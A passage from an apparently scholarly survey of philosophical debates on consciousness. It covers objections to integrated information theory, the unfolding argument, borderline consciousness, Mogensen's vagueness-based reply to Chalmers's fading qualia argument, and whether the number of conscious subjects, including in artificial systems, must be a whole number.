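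Shanahan supposes that the patient is Tononi himself, who doesn't know about the procedure. After it, his digital twin still defends integrated information theory and insists that he is conscious. Then somebody shows the twin a scan of his head in which all the neurons are inactive. He could refuse to believe the scan, admit that he isn't conscious or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection, because he reasons as Tononi does, and Tononi and Koch hold that a person can be absolutely certain only of their own consciousness. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin was wrong.

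Next, Shanahan imagines that someone tortures the twin and then switches the original neurons back on, with their connections changed as they would have been had the neurons stayed on. According to the theory, nobody suffered, but Tononi will remember agony. The experimenters then offer Tononi $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memories erased before the switch back. If the theory is true, he would earn the money without suffering, but Shanahan doubts that even its most committed and impoverished supporter would accept.

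But a supporter could refuse the money and still accept the theory. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a gun is unloaded won't let a stranger fire it at him for $10,000. Even a small chance that functionalism is true would be a good reason to turn down the offer.

Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is more damaging. He grants that a machine could calculate Φ from a scan of its own wiring and report the result. If digital parts replaced its components, a new scan would give a low value and the machine would correctly report that it wasn't conscious. But people don't decide whether they are conscious by measuring Φ. Tononi and his twin both claim to be conscious because of matching chains of cause and effect, in which the value of Φ plays no part. It is then hard to see why Tononi's claim should count as knowledge and his twin's as a mistake.

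Partway through Shanahan's procedure, the patient would have less consciousness but would report no change. This is close to Chalmers's problem about Joe, who described bright colours that he no longer saw. A defender of the theory could borrow Bostrom's idea and say that only the quantity of experience had fallen. But the theory also explains the quality of experience by how a system's parts affect one another, which the procedure changes too. So the patient's experience would probably change in quality as well as decrease in quantity, and he would be wrong about it.

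Shanahan would keep Φ because he thinks a measure of this kind could help scientists and doctors, even if it doesn't settle what consciousness is.

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned the difference between recurrent and feedforward networks into a general objection in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019). It applies to any theory on which consciousness depends on a particular causal structure such as a loop:

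1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing them with what people report or do.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time.
3. So the two networks would produce the same reports in every experiment.
4. According to the theory, one of them is conscious and the other isn't, or is less conscious.
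5. No experiment of this kind could confirm that difference, so the theory is either false or impossible to test.

They call the second step unfolding, because each time step of the original network's activity gets its own layer in the new network. If we divide time into milliseconds, unfolding one minute of a brain's activity could require 60,000 copies of the brain. Nobody will build such a system, but the argument only requires that it be possible.

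Integrated information theory implies that an unfolded brain experiences nothing, even if it reports seeing red. If we trust the report, the theory is false, but if we reject the report because it conflicts with the theory, we are using the theory to dismiss evidence against it.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that this objection assumes that only inputs and outputs matter, which a supporter of the theory has no reason to grant. Supporters begin from their own experience. They test the theory on people, whose reports they have ordinary reasons to trust, and only then apply it to strange systems. For example, the cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people can lose it and remain conscious. Integrated information theory explains this by the arrangement of the cerebellum's circuits in many units that hardly interact.

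Supporters are right that such a theory can make predictions about human brains that experiments could contradict. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory and global workspace theory on 256 people, who looked at clearly visible images while researchers recorded their brain activity. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronized activity at the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find. Global workspace theory predicted a second ignition when an image disappeared, which was mostly absent. Neither result refutes the central idea of either theory.

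But tests on people can't settle the disagreement about unfolded brains. A rival theory could agree with integrated information theory about every human brain but attribute consciousness to feedforward systems with the same outputs. The two theories would make the same predictions for everyone who could take part in an experiment. We could prefer one for being simpler or explaining more, but we would have no independent way to check what it implied about the feedforward systems. Functionalists likewise have no independent way to check their claim that a digital copy of Tononi would be as conscious as he is.

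## Borderline consciousness and a new reply to the fading argument (2006–2025)

Chalmers's argument against fading assumes that Joe, who has chips in place of about half his neurons, definitely has some experience, however dull. Mogensen replies that there might be no fact about whether Joe has any. The main version of his reply works only if experience can have borderline cases, which many philosophers think is impossible.

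A borderline case of something is different from a very small amount of it (Section 1). Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, illustrates the difference with money. Someone with one penny has almost no money but definitely has some. Someone whose last dollar is on its way to a creditor may be a borderline case of having money, and the same would be true with a million dollars. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, allows that experience can be more or less intense but denies that the statement "this creature is conscious" can be more or less true.

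### Why functionalists need borderline cases

Functional organization has no sharp boundaries. On global workspace theory, for example, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough. Schwitzgebel asks how many systems have to receive it, which ones and for how long, and the theory has no exact answers. Theories based on learning, memory or self-representation raise similar questions. If being conscious means having enough of some such feature, and there is no exact threshold, some creatures will be borderline cases.

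Antony (2006) argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if our concept of a conscious state has no borderline cases, and is accurate in this respect, then common versions of functionalism are false. The same is true of common versions of the identity theory, on which mental states are physical states of the brain, because the exact boundaries of brain states are no clearer than those of functional states.

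Some functionalists see no problem in this. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers says we could stipulate how closely an animal's broadcasting has to resemble ours for us to call it conscious. We wouldn't be discovering a boundary, but he thinks this doesn't matter, because on his theory nothing extra comes into the world with consciousness.

Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness has borderline cases by ruling out the alternatives, which are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that a sharp line divides the conscious from the unconscious. The first two options lead back to the same problem. Someone who thinks that every electron is conscious still has to say which groups of particles are. If every group is, however scattered, each particle in your body belongs to something like 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. A philosopher who says that nothing is conscious,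 because the word carries false assumptions, will need another word for what people have and stones lack, and that word will have either a sharp boundary or borderline cases.

A sharp line could mark a big change or a tiny one. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so you can suddenly cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. Schwitzgebel finds no such general pattern in sleep, anaesthesia, fetal development or across animal species, where different capacities often change at different times. A defender of the sharp line could say that experience jumps while little else changes, but then experience would have little connection with what creatures do, which no functionalist can accept.

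Alternatively, the line could mark the smallest amount of experience, such as a single grey dot. It is then hard to say which animal has so little. A lizard's eyes take in so much that if it has visual experience at all, it presumably sees more than a dot, and Schwitzgebel thinks the same of ants and snails. Only something much simpler would fit, which leads towards the view that nearly everything is conscious. This part of his argument assumes that an animal's experience is about as rich as the information its senses take in. Global workspace theorists could disagree, because they think much perception is unconscious even in people.

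Godfrey-Smith, who argues from evolution that experience arose gradually, suspects that our way of talking makes in-between cases look impossible. Asking whether there is "something it is like" to be a jellyfish suggests that some object must either exist or not. But we also say that a man has a limp, though a limp is only a way of walking, and it can be unclear whether a slight stiffness counts as one. He thinks experience may turn out to resemble life, which is better understood as a cluster of capacities involving metabolism and reproduction. An early animal might have had only some of the capacities that together make up experience in us.

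### The case for a sharp line

People who reject borderline experience often begin by trying to imagine it. We can imagine a snail with a faint feeling or with none, but when we try to imagine a state in between, we imagine a feeling. Schwitzgebel replies that the task makes no sense, because it asks what it is definitely like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. Someone who looks at a crowd through a filter that shows only definitely bald people will never see a borderline case, but shouldn't conclude that there aren't any.

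Antony tried to turn the intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague* (2008). He lists four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that "conscious state" can't meet all of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, anyone who fully understands a vague word can imagine a series of cases in which some ingredient gradually changes. For "bald", the ingredient is the amount of hair. Experience seems to have no such ingredient. Having a point of view or feeling something implies being conscious, so neither can be present before experience begins. Neurons or functions could change gradually, but they aren't part of our concept of consciousness, since dualists and materialists share that concept.

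Simon thinks that Antony's requirement is either too weak to prove anything or too strong, and he mentions Berit Brogaard's objection that the strong version would prevent even "bald" from being vague. His own argument is more careful:

1. Whenever something is a borderline case of a word, some description of it would show a sufficiently competent speaker why it is borderline. "Five feet ten" does this for "tall" in a room of ordinary European men.
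2. We can conceive of zombies, creatures physically just like conscious beings but without any experience.
3. So however fully we describe a creature's body and functions, we can't rule out by reasoning alone that it is a zombie. Such a description therefore can't show that it is a borderline case of being conscious.
4. Descriptions in terms of experience can't show this either.
5. So nothing is a borderline case of being conscious.

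To support the fourth step, Simon considers descriptions that other philosophers have suggested. We might describe someone who feels either pain or nothing, where it is vague which. But then we need a description that shows why this is a borderline case of pain, and that is just as hard to find. Or we might describe someone falling asleep, or listening to quieter and quieter sounds until she can't tell whether she hears anything. We are unsure about these cases, but experience could still stop at an exact moment that nobody can identify.

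Many functionalists accept that zombies are conceivable and deny only that they are possible, so they have more reason to question the first premise. Schwitzgebel thinks the argument reveals at most a limit in our concept. People in 1500 could talk about gold and living things without understanding what made something gold or alive. They might have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold and that everything was either alive or not, when in fact the boundary between lead and gold is fairly sharp and some things are arguably borderline cases of life.

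In *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2023), Hall criticised both arguments. According to Schwitzgebel, Hall's objections mainly concern the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. One doubt of this kind is that the boundary between clear and borderline cases is often also unclear. Suppose a man's height is near the point where "tall" stops being definitely true and becomes borderline. If he is a borderline case, even the most competent speaker can't tell that he is from his exact height. The first premise then seems to fail for an ordinary word like "tall".

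Another worry is that an agony and a mild itch both seem to be fully experiences, and neither seems closer to the border of consciousness, whereas one bald man can be closer to the border of baldness than another. Schwitzgebel replies that a category can have borderline cases even if its clear members belong to it equally, as buses and bicycles are equally vehicles but a piece of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline case.

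Simon also limits his conclusion. He allows that we may one day have new concepts, perhaps of the inner nature of matter, that let us describe borderline cases of experience. And he argues only that "conscious" isn't vague, so there may still be cases where, for another reason, it is unsettled whether the word applies.

David Papineau proposed such a reason. He imagines people who have a word for whale oil, and traders who bring them a petroleum product that looks and burns just like it. People's use of the word may never have settled whether it meant oil from whales or anything that works like it, so there may be no right answer about whether it applies to the new product. Papineau thinks it is similarly unsettled whether "conscious" refers to a state of neurons or to the role the state plays. A silicon duplicate of a person would then be an indeterminate case, even with no neurons at all.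 Schwitzgebel is less sure, because he thinks "conscious" refers to an obvious feature that all our experiences share.

Michael Tye accepts much of what both sides say. According to a review of his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that borderline cases of consciousness make no sense and that no sharp line separates conscious systems from unconscious ones. He concludes that even the most basic parts of matter have consciousness. Schwitzgebel explains that, on Tye's view, all matter has an intrinsic property that Tye calls consciousness*, and a creature is conscious if matter with this property is organized in the right way, roughly as workspace theories describe. But it can be indeterminate whether an animal's matter is organized in this way, and therefore whether the animal is conscious. Tye has thus added a new basic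 property to matter without avoiding this indeterminacy.

### A bronze statue that turns to gold

Mogensen writes on behalf of someone who thinks that experience requires a biological brain. We can set out his main reply to Chalmers as follows:

1. Dave's vivid experience of the basketball game is a particular pattern of activity across his whole brain. Any definitely different experience would be a definitely different pattern.
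2. The chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the pattern never changes into another one.
3. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear that this is still a pattern of brain activity, because it is vague how much of a brain has to consist of neurons.
4. So partway along the series, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and it is definite that he has no other experience.
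5. So it is indeterminate whether Joe has any experience.

He compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle. Admirers replace tiny pieces of it with gold and keep its shape exactly the same. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle. But it definitely never holds a bronze of Plato, and Aristotle's features never blur.

Chalmers had argued that experience would either fade or suddenly disappear. In Mogensen's description, Joe never sees a tepid pink. Whether his experience suddenly disappears depends on how vagueness works. For example, if Dave has only 100 neurons, and we could reasonably require any number from 40 to 60 of them to remain before we call what is in his head a brain, there are 21 admissible cut-offs.

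On one theory, vagueness produces truth-value gaps. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On another theory, truth comes in degrees, which we can measure here by the proportion of admissible cut-offs on which a statement is true. The table shows both theories applied to the statement that the patient sees bright red.

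| Neurons left | Cut-offs on which he has a brain | With truth-value gaps | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21 of 21 | True | 1 |
| 55 | 16 of 21 | Neither | 0.76 |
| 50 | 11 of 21 | Neither | 0.52 |
| 45 | 6 of 21 | Neither | 0.29 |
| 40 | 1 of 21 | Neither | 0.05 |
| 39 | 0 of 21 | False | 0 |

The claim that the patient sees bright red with 50 neurons left and nothing with 49 is true only if the cut-off is exactly 50, which is just one of the 21 cut-offs. The same goes for every other neuron in the range, so we can't truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended his experience. The statement that he has the whole experience becomes less true by about 0.05 at each step. A value of 0.52 means that this statement is about half true, not that there is 0.52 of an experience in Bostrom's sense.

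Chalmers's point about self-knowledge no longer applies either, because there is no cut-off on which a conscious person is badly mistaken about his own experience. With 50 neurons left, the patient sees bright red on 11 cut-offs and is right to say so. On the other ten, he has no conscious experience.

Joe may still be wrong if he says that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen doesn't find this troubling, because Robot says the same thing, and anyone who denies that Robot has experiences has already accepted that Robot is wrong. Chalmers's claim about self-knowledge is meant to generalize from ordinary conscious people. There is no agreed example of a borderline conscious person, so we can't tell from our evidence how well such people would judge their own condition.

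Chalmers has the intuition that experience can't be indeterminate, and he could reject the reply on that basis. Mogensen thinks this comes close to assuming what Chalmers needs to prove, since someone who identifies experience with brain activity will expect it to have vague boundaries. Most functionalists can't make this objection without endangering their own view, because Antony's conditional applies to them too. Chalmers is better placed because he thinks basic laws connect experience with organization, and those laws could contain an exact threshold. But he rejected sudden disappearance partly because basic laws don't contain such jumps. According to Schwitzgebel, Chalmers avoids thresholds by attributing experience to very simple systems, perhaps even thermostats.

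### The sentence that becomes fainter

The theory of truth-value gaps has the odd consequence that "replacing some neuron ended his experience" is true, although it isn't true of any particular neuron. This is because some neuron is the last one needed on every cut-off. Epistemicism, a third theory of vagueness, holds that every vague word has an exact boundary, but nobody can find out where it is. The true cut-off in the example might be 47, in which case the patient's vivid experience would vanish when the surgeons left him with 46 neurons. Chalmers thought this kind of sudden disappearance incredible, so Mogensen offers a second reply for those who accept epistemicism.

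He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again in pencil, pressing more lightly each time, until there is no sentence on the page. The writing becomes fainter, but it describes bright yellow socks for as long as there is a sentence at all, and then it describes nothing. Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, here the bright socks, from its vehicle, here the pencil marks. A vehicle can degrade gradually while its content stays the same until the vehicle no longer represents anything.

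Experiences represent things too, such as a bright yellow jersey. Mogensen suggests that as chips replace neurons, the vehicle of Joe's experience degrades while the jersey looks just as bright to him. At some point the vehicle is too degraded to be an experience, and the jersey stops looking any way to him. As long as Joe's experience represents the same things as Dave's, he has little chance of noticing a difference, because people mostly learn about their experience by attending to what it represents. If you try to examine your experience of a blue sky, you generally end up examining the blue of the sky.

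But the comparison with pencil marks isn't very close, because the signals in Joe's head don't become weaker. A closer comparison would be replacing the graphite in the sentence with ink of the same colour, one speck at a time, and nobody would say that this made the sentence disappear. Mogensen can answer that it would become an ink sentence, just as the chips might represent a yellow jersey without any experience of one, which he allows. This makes sense of the sudden loss for someone who already thinks that experience requires neurons, but a functionalist still has no reason to expect it.

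Mogensen also questions Chalmers's objection that switching back and forth between a single neuron and its replacement chip would make a whole field of experience blink on and off. Some researchers think ordinary experience already consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If they are right, we would not expect people to notice the gaps, because they experience nothing during them.

### Losing experience at a tipping point

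Sebastián and Martínez defend sudden disappearance in another way in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024). They think philosophers too readily assume that a big change in something requires a big change in what it depends on. Systems often spend most of their time near stable states, and a tiny change can remove a stable state. For example, if you slowly tilt a canoe and let go, it will right itself unless you have reached the angle at which it rolls over.

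Sebastián and Martínez use the equation from Section 2 as their example. In that equation, vividness (H) has no stable value above zero once the measure of active neurons (L) falls below −0.25. They say that experience then quickly disappears.

Besides the objections in Section 2, Mogensen replies that Chalmers was ruling out jumps in magnitudes, such as vividness. Here only the stability of H changes abruptly, and stability isn't obviously a magnitude. Any vividness above zero implies that there is an experience, whether or not the value is stable, which is a problem for Sebastián and Martínez if they say that someone is conscious only while H is at a stable value.

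He adds that without further assumptions, we can't say whether H falls quickly or slowly. But the equation gives a reason to expect a slow fall in the case that matters, where a single neuron takes L just past the threshold. The less L passes the threshold, the longer the fall lasts. If L drops to −0.5, H takes about 1.3 units of time to fall from 0.71 to 0.5. If L drops only to −0.26, the same fall takes about 15 units, and at −0.2501 it takes about 160.

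### Replacing only the visual neurons

According to Mogensen's main reply, a duller or poorer experience never replaces Dave's original one. This seems doubtful if the surgeons choose which neurons to replace. Suppose they first replace all the neurons that handle vision and no others. Joe would then presumably hear the crowd but see nothing, yet he would still describe the red uniforms. He would be a conscious person who was badly wrong about his experience, so Chalmers's argument would work again.

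To prevent this, Mogensen relies on a form of neural holism on which activity in one part of the brain produces experience only as part of a larger pattern that combines information from many regions, so the neurons that handle hearing can't produce an experience of the crowd on their own. If the larger pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe both hears and sees as Dave does. If it doesn't, he experiences nothing. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he hears or sees anything. Mallah's argument about partial brains depended on the opposite assumption, that each working part keeps its share of the experience.

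Mogensen argues that holism does not have the absurd implication that damage to the visual areas of an ordinary brain would leave a patient unable to hear. On this account, the neurons that remain after such damage take part in a new overall pattern that contains no visual information. This pattern is still definitely brain activity, and it produces an experience without sight. In Joe's case, the chips keep supplying visual information, so the overall pattern is the same as before.

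Suppose that 30 of Joe's 100 neurons handle vision and that chips replace all 30. He has 70 neurons left, which is enough on every admissible cut-off, so the biological theorist has to accept that he definitely sees bright red, although his whole visual system is silicon. If vision used 70 neurons instead, replacing them would leave only 30, and he would definitely hear nothing, even though every neuron that handles hearing still worked. The theorist can't solve this problem by requiring a region to have living neurons before it contributes its share, because Joe would then lose his sight, keep his hearing and not notice the loss.

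A bronze statue with a gold nose is still a bronze statue, so this is not contradictory. But if a silicon visual system can help produce visual experience when there are enough neurons elsewhere, it is harder to see why silicon couldn't do so without them. Mogensen's reply shows that the biological view is consistent here but doesn't explain why the neurons are necessary.

The case for neural holism comes mainly from a similar view about experience itself. On this view, the parts of an experience, such as the sound of a crowd and the red of a jersey, are conscious only because they belong to a single overall experience. A pain can still continue while the rest of a person's experience changes, just as a wave can pass from air into water even though at each moment it is only a disturbance in whatever it is passing through. The view would explain why everything a person experiences at one time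 seems to belong together. If experiences are patterns of brain activity, and their parts are parts of those patterns, neural holism follows.

Chalmers can't easily reject this, because he and Tim Bayne defended holism about experience in 2003, though Chalmers has since qualified his view. Other philosophers might reject it because of local theories like Lamme's, but those theories also cast doubt on Chalmers's claim that people know their own experience (see Section 2). Mogensen admits that it may be possible to reject holism without relying on a local theory, as Geoffrey Lee does, but he thinks his own weaker version of holism avoids Lee's objections.

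### What functionalists lose

Mogensen uses the neural theory as an illustration, and says that the same reply would work for any theory on which experience needs a biological basis. He doesn't argue that functionalism is false or that experience depends on neurons, and he takes no position on whether a silicon copy of a brain could exist. In the abstract of his March 2024 working paper, he concludes that we should be less confident that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

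How much less confident someone should be depends on why they held the view. A person who became a functionalist because nothing else seemed to make sense of Joe now has an alternative, though it requires her to accept both borderline experience and holism. A person who thinks that pain just is whatever plays a certain causal role never relied on the argument about Joe, so she has little reason to become less confident. She will say that Joe's experience never becomes borderline, since his organization never changes, and that borderline cases arise only when a system's organization becomes unclear, as in Bostrom's unreliable computers.

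## Fractional numbers of conscious subjects (2024–2026)

A system's organization can also leave it unclear how many conscious beings there are. Suppose surgeons connect two people's brains, one nerve fibre at a time, until there is one brain with one field of experience. Each experience along the way might be whole, so that no one ever has 0.3 of a pain in Bostrom's sense. But partway through, it may be hard to say whether one or two beings are having them.

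*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) calls such beings subjects. It defines a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another, and that includes every experience unified with all of them. Two experiences are unified if there is something it is like to have them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) gives the example of a driver at a red light who sees protesters crossing the road while a song plays on her radio. The sight and the song are unified, but neither is unified with what the driver behind her is feeling.

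One body might contain two separate bundles, so a subject in this sense is not the same as a person or a body. This definition makes Schwitzgebel and Nelson's task harder, because most people assume that fields of experience can't overlap the way the bodies of conjoined twins do.

### Dennett's drafts and the case against whole numbers

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that the brain has no single place where everything comes together to be experienced. At any moment it contains many drafts of what is happening, in different places and at different stages of editing. He later compared consciousness to fame, saying that a pain is conscious to the extent that it influences other processes in the brain, such as those for speech and planning. When Schwitzgebel announced the first draft of the paper in *New in Draft* (2024), he wrote that it grew out of Dennett's complaint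 about "the myth of selves as brain-pearls". He and Nelson think Dennett would have agreed that the number of subjects can be indeterminate, but they admit that Dennett's scepticism about consciousness could be read as implying that there are always exactly zero subjects.

Their argument doesn't depend on Dennett's theory. We can set it out as follows:

1. The number of subjects depends on the structure of brains or other systems.
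2. On most theories of consciousness, this structure can change in tiny steps, from a system with no subject to a system with one, or from two subjects to one.
3. If the number of subjects is always a determinate whole number, a single tiny step in each such series must change it.
4. It is implausible that this happens in every possible series.
5. So in some possible systems, the number of subjects is not a determinate whole number.

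Someone who thinks that every collection of particles is conscious can deny that the number of subjects changes at all. This is how Luke Roelofs, who described the joining of two brains in 2019, avoids the conclusion that the number can be fractional. Integrated information theory also avoids it, because its rules always produce a whole number of subjects, but they have the drawback of requiring very sharp boundaries.

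Others reject the fourth step. *Mind is uncountable* describes a surgeon who cuts an awake patient's brain in half, one fibre at a time, and argues that no single cut could turn one experience into two. Readers replied that small physical changes often have large effects, since a neuron either fires or doesn't. The author partly conceded the point, because a moment of experience seems to last about a tenth of a second, long enough for the brain to tip from one state into another. But brain imaging should then be able to detect the tipping. The readers' reply also does less damage to Schwitzgebel and Nelson's argument than it might seem to, because even if human brains do tip, anyone who insists on whole numbers of subjects must claim that every possible system would tip, and always at the right place.

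### From no subject to 201

The simplest cases lie between zero and one, such as a fetus developing a brain or a computer slowly becoming more sophisticated. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suppose we knew that a global workspace of size 1,000 produced no subject, one of size 2,000 produced exactly one, and every size in between produced something definitely intermediate. We could then use fractions, but we would still have to choose a scale. For a workspace of size 1,250, a straight line gives 0.25 of a subject, a logarithmic scale gives 0.32, and one S-shaped curve gives 0.16. Schwitzgebel and Nelson don't pick a scale, and the choice is as hard to justify as the choice between ways of scoring Bostrom's unreliable gates.

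A number such as 0.9 could also measure how close a case is to definitely containing a subject, when it is indeterminate whether there is one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish this indeterminacy from a definite fraction, such as exactly 0.3589 of a subject, and argue only that at least one of the two is possible. They admit that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction, and they find that philosophers accept indeterminacy more readily. So they defend examples such as 7/8 of a subject as possibilities that shouldn't be dismissed, but their argument doesn't establish that any system contains a fractional subject.

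Their cases in which the number of subjects falls between one and a larger number start with Roelofs's joined brains and move on to a machine with 201 parts, a computer orbiting a planet and 200 robots on the surface. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, took the machine from a novel by Ann Leckie. If the computer does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures and sounds, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and the computer only relays messages, there are 200. If all of them think for themselves and exchange brief messages, there are 201.

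Now suppose the robots and the computer share the work more closely. Twenty robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen estimate that half the flowers are blue, and four estimate 70 per cent. The computer could adopt the majority's estimate or take the average, which is 54 per cent, and the robots could then revise their own. A robot's local plan to pick one flower might have a strength of 3.4 and the computer's plan to pick another a strength of 2.6. The robot would then follow the stronger plan, regardless of its source. With enough of this sharing, it becomes arbitrary whether we attribute the decision to the robot or to the whole system. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that some arrangements would be neither clearly one mind nor clearly 201 minds.

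Splitting the difference and saying that there are 101 would be misleading, because that suggests a crowd of 101 ordinary people. A single number also can't describe how some robots might be more closely connected to the computer than others. Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare the system to a sky full of clouds. We may be unable to count the clouds but still able to map exactly where they are thick and thin. *Mind is uncountable* similarly proposes a graph of the connections between parts of experience, which we could divide into separate minds when convenient.

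### When A goes with B, and B with C

We usually assume that unity is transitive, meaning that if experience A is unified with B, and B with C, then A is unified with C. In partial unity, A and C would each be unified with B but not with each other. Schwitzgebel's *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (2024) illustrates this possibility with a numerical model based on Dennett's idea of fame.

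A hypothetical system has two million numbered processes, each of which can represent the states of some others. In this system, a process is conscious if enough of the others in its group represent it. There are two subjects if processes 1 to 1,000,000 can represent only one another and the remaining million can represent only one another, but there is one subject if every process can represent every other.

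In the case Schwitzgebel calls Overlap, processes 950,001 to 1,050,000 belong to both groups. Process 312,421, the taste of a cookie, becomes famous in the first group, and the sight of an aeroplane becomes famous in the second. Process 1,000,020, the sound of a bell, belongs to both groups and becomes famous in both. The sound of the bell is then unified with each of the other two experiences, but no subject experiences the cookie and the aeroplane together. This description assumes that the 100,000 shared processes are too few to form a third subject, since they can represent both the cookie and the aeroplane.

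Overlap still seems to contain two subjects, who share an experience. Subjects become much harder to count if each process can represent the processes numbered within a million of it. Process 1 can then represent every process up to 1,000,001, process 2 every process up to 1,000,002, and so on. If each different group is a subject, there are almost two million subjects.

| Which processes can represent each other | Possible links | Number of subjects |
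|---|---|---|
| Those in the same half | 2 trillion | Two |
| Those in the same half, with 100,000 in both | About 2.2 trillion | Two, who share some experiences |
| Those within a million of each other | About 3 trillion | No good answer |
| All of them | 4 trillion | One |

Schwitzgebel thinks it would be odd if a system with two subjects came to have almost two million when its number of links grew by only 50%. Neighbouring subjects might also have exactly the same experiences. For example, if process 1,000,002 never became famous, the first two subjects' experiences would not differ.

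One could accept these odd results and still count each bundle of experiences as one subject, just as {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are definitely two sets even though they share most of their members. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer with two pairs of aliens. In the first pair, each alien has a million experiences of its own and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor, so they are plainly two subjects. In the second pair, they share a million experiences, but a green dot on the left is not unified with a red dot on the right. Counting bundles again gives two subjects, although this system would behave almost exactly like a single subject. In their 2023 paper, 200 robots share 999,999 experiences and each has one more of its own. Switching off those 200 small experiences would reduce the number of bundles from 200 to one but hardly change what anything felt like.

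This seems a good reason not to care very much about the number of bundles. But Schwitzgebel and Nelson defined subjects as bundles, which makes the second pair of aliens two subjects. To get a different answer, Schwitzgebel and Nelson have to say that experiences belong to one subject when they are unified enough, as they suggest at the end of their discussion. The case against whole numbers is stronger when the unity of two experiences is itself a matter of degree or indeterminate, because then there is no definite set of bundles to count.

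### Trying to imagine partial unity

Philosophers such as Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne have objected that we can't conceive of partly unified experience. If we try to imagine the warmth of tea partly unified with the taste of cake, we may imagine the warmth together with a faint taste, but that experience is still fully unified. If we separate the warmth and the taste completely, we have two experiences.

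Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, as Schwitzgebel did about borderline experience, that this test requires something contradictory. We would have to bring experiences that aren't fully unified into one unified act of imagination. Nobody can imagine what it is like to have one person's taste of tea together with another person's experience of a sonata, because there is nothing it is like, yet both experiences exist. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that a creature with a partly divided brain might imagine partial unity with an imagination that was itself partly divided. Roelofs argues more optimistically that ordinary perception, in which we are aware of several things together, already gives us some idea of what unity between different subjects might be like.

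This reply shows that being unable to imagine partial unity doesn't make it impossible. It doesn't establish that partial unity is possible, and someone may still think that unity is transitive by its nature. Real-life examples are also hard to interpret. *Mind is uncountable* mentions twins with connected brains, one of whom can faintly detect what the other sees when her own eyes are covered. This could be partial unity, or the twin could have a faint visual experience of her own.

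The same uncertainty arises for people who, to treat epilepsy, have had the main connection between the halves of their brain cut. In experiments, such a patient may be unable to compare an object in her left hand with one in her right, although both halves of her brain can respond to a loud bell. Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that the patient is one person but contains two subjects. According to the partial unity account, she has a single experience of the bell, unified with what she feels in each hand. Bayne argued in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) that her consciousness is always fully unified, because it switches between the two halves.

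### Artificial systems with several workspaces

In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that if artificial systems can be conscious, we shouldn't expect their experience to be as unified or definite as ours seems to be. He starts from Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, according to which a human brain has a single workspace and ignition is all-or-none. These features would explain why our experiences seem to belong together and why each seems definitely present or absent.

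Engineers don't have to copy this design. Suppose a robot has three systems that control speech and four that control movement. A camera image reaches all seven, a sound reaches only the three for speech, and a touch reaches only the four for movement. If availability to the same systems makes experiences unified, the image is unified with both the sound and the touch, but the sound and the touch are not unified with each other. A signal might also reach only some of the systems in each group, or reach them too weakly for all of them to use it. Schwitzgebel thinks it could then be indeterminate whether the signal is conscious.

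The argument assumes that to be conscious is to be available in this way. If ignition is only a sign of consciousness in human brains, we can't infer much about a robot in which ignition is partial. The argument also assumes that the theory has no strict minimum. A theorist could say that information is conscious only if it reaches every system, so partial broadcasts would be definitely unconscious. But it is hard to see why a signal that reaches six of seven systems should produce no experience, particularly since the number of systems depends partly on how we describe the robot. Schwitzgebel adds that his conclusion is at least as easy to reach on most other theories, with integrated information theory as the exception. He also wonders whether memory and introspection make human experience seem more unified than it is.

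### Many subjects in one brain

Another proposal still counts conscious subjects in whole numbers, but holds that an ordinary brain contains many of them, as subsystems whose experiences the person never notices or reports. iCog's *split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* describes a similar view, on which a whole brain's consciousness is made up of the consciousness of its two halves, and each half is made up of smaller conscious parts.

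The main argument is that the brain has conscious parts because some of its parts would be conscious if they operated alone, and being inside a larger conscious system doesn't stop a part from being conscious. Functionalists may find the second premise hard to reject. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the people of China using radios to reproduce the organization of a human mind for an hour. If functionalism implies that the nation would be conscious, then a conscious system can have conscious parts, because the citizens would remain conscious.

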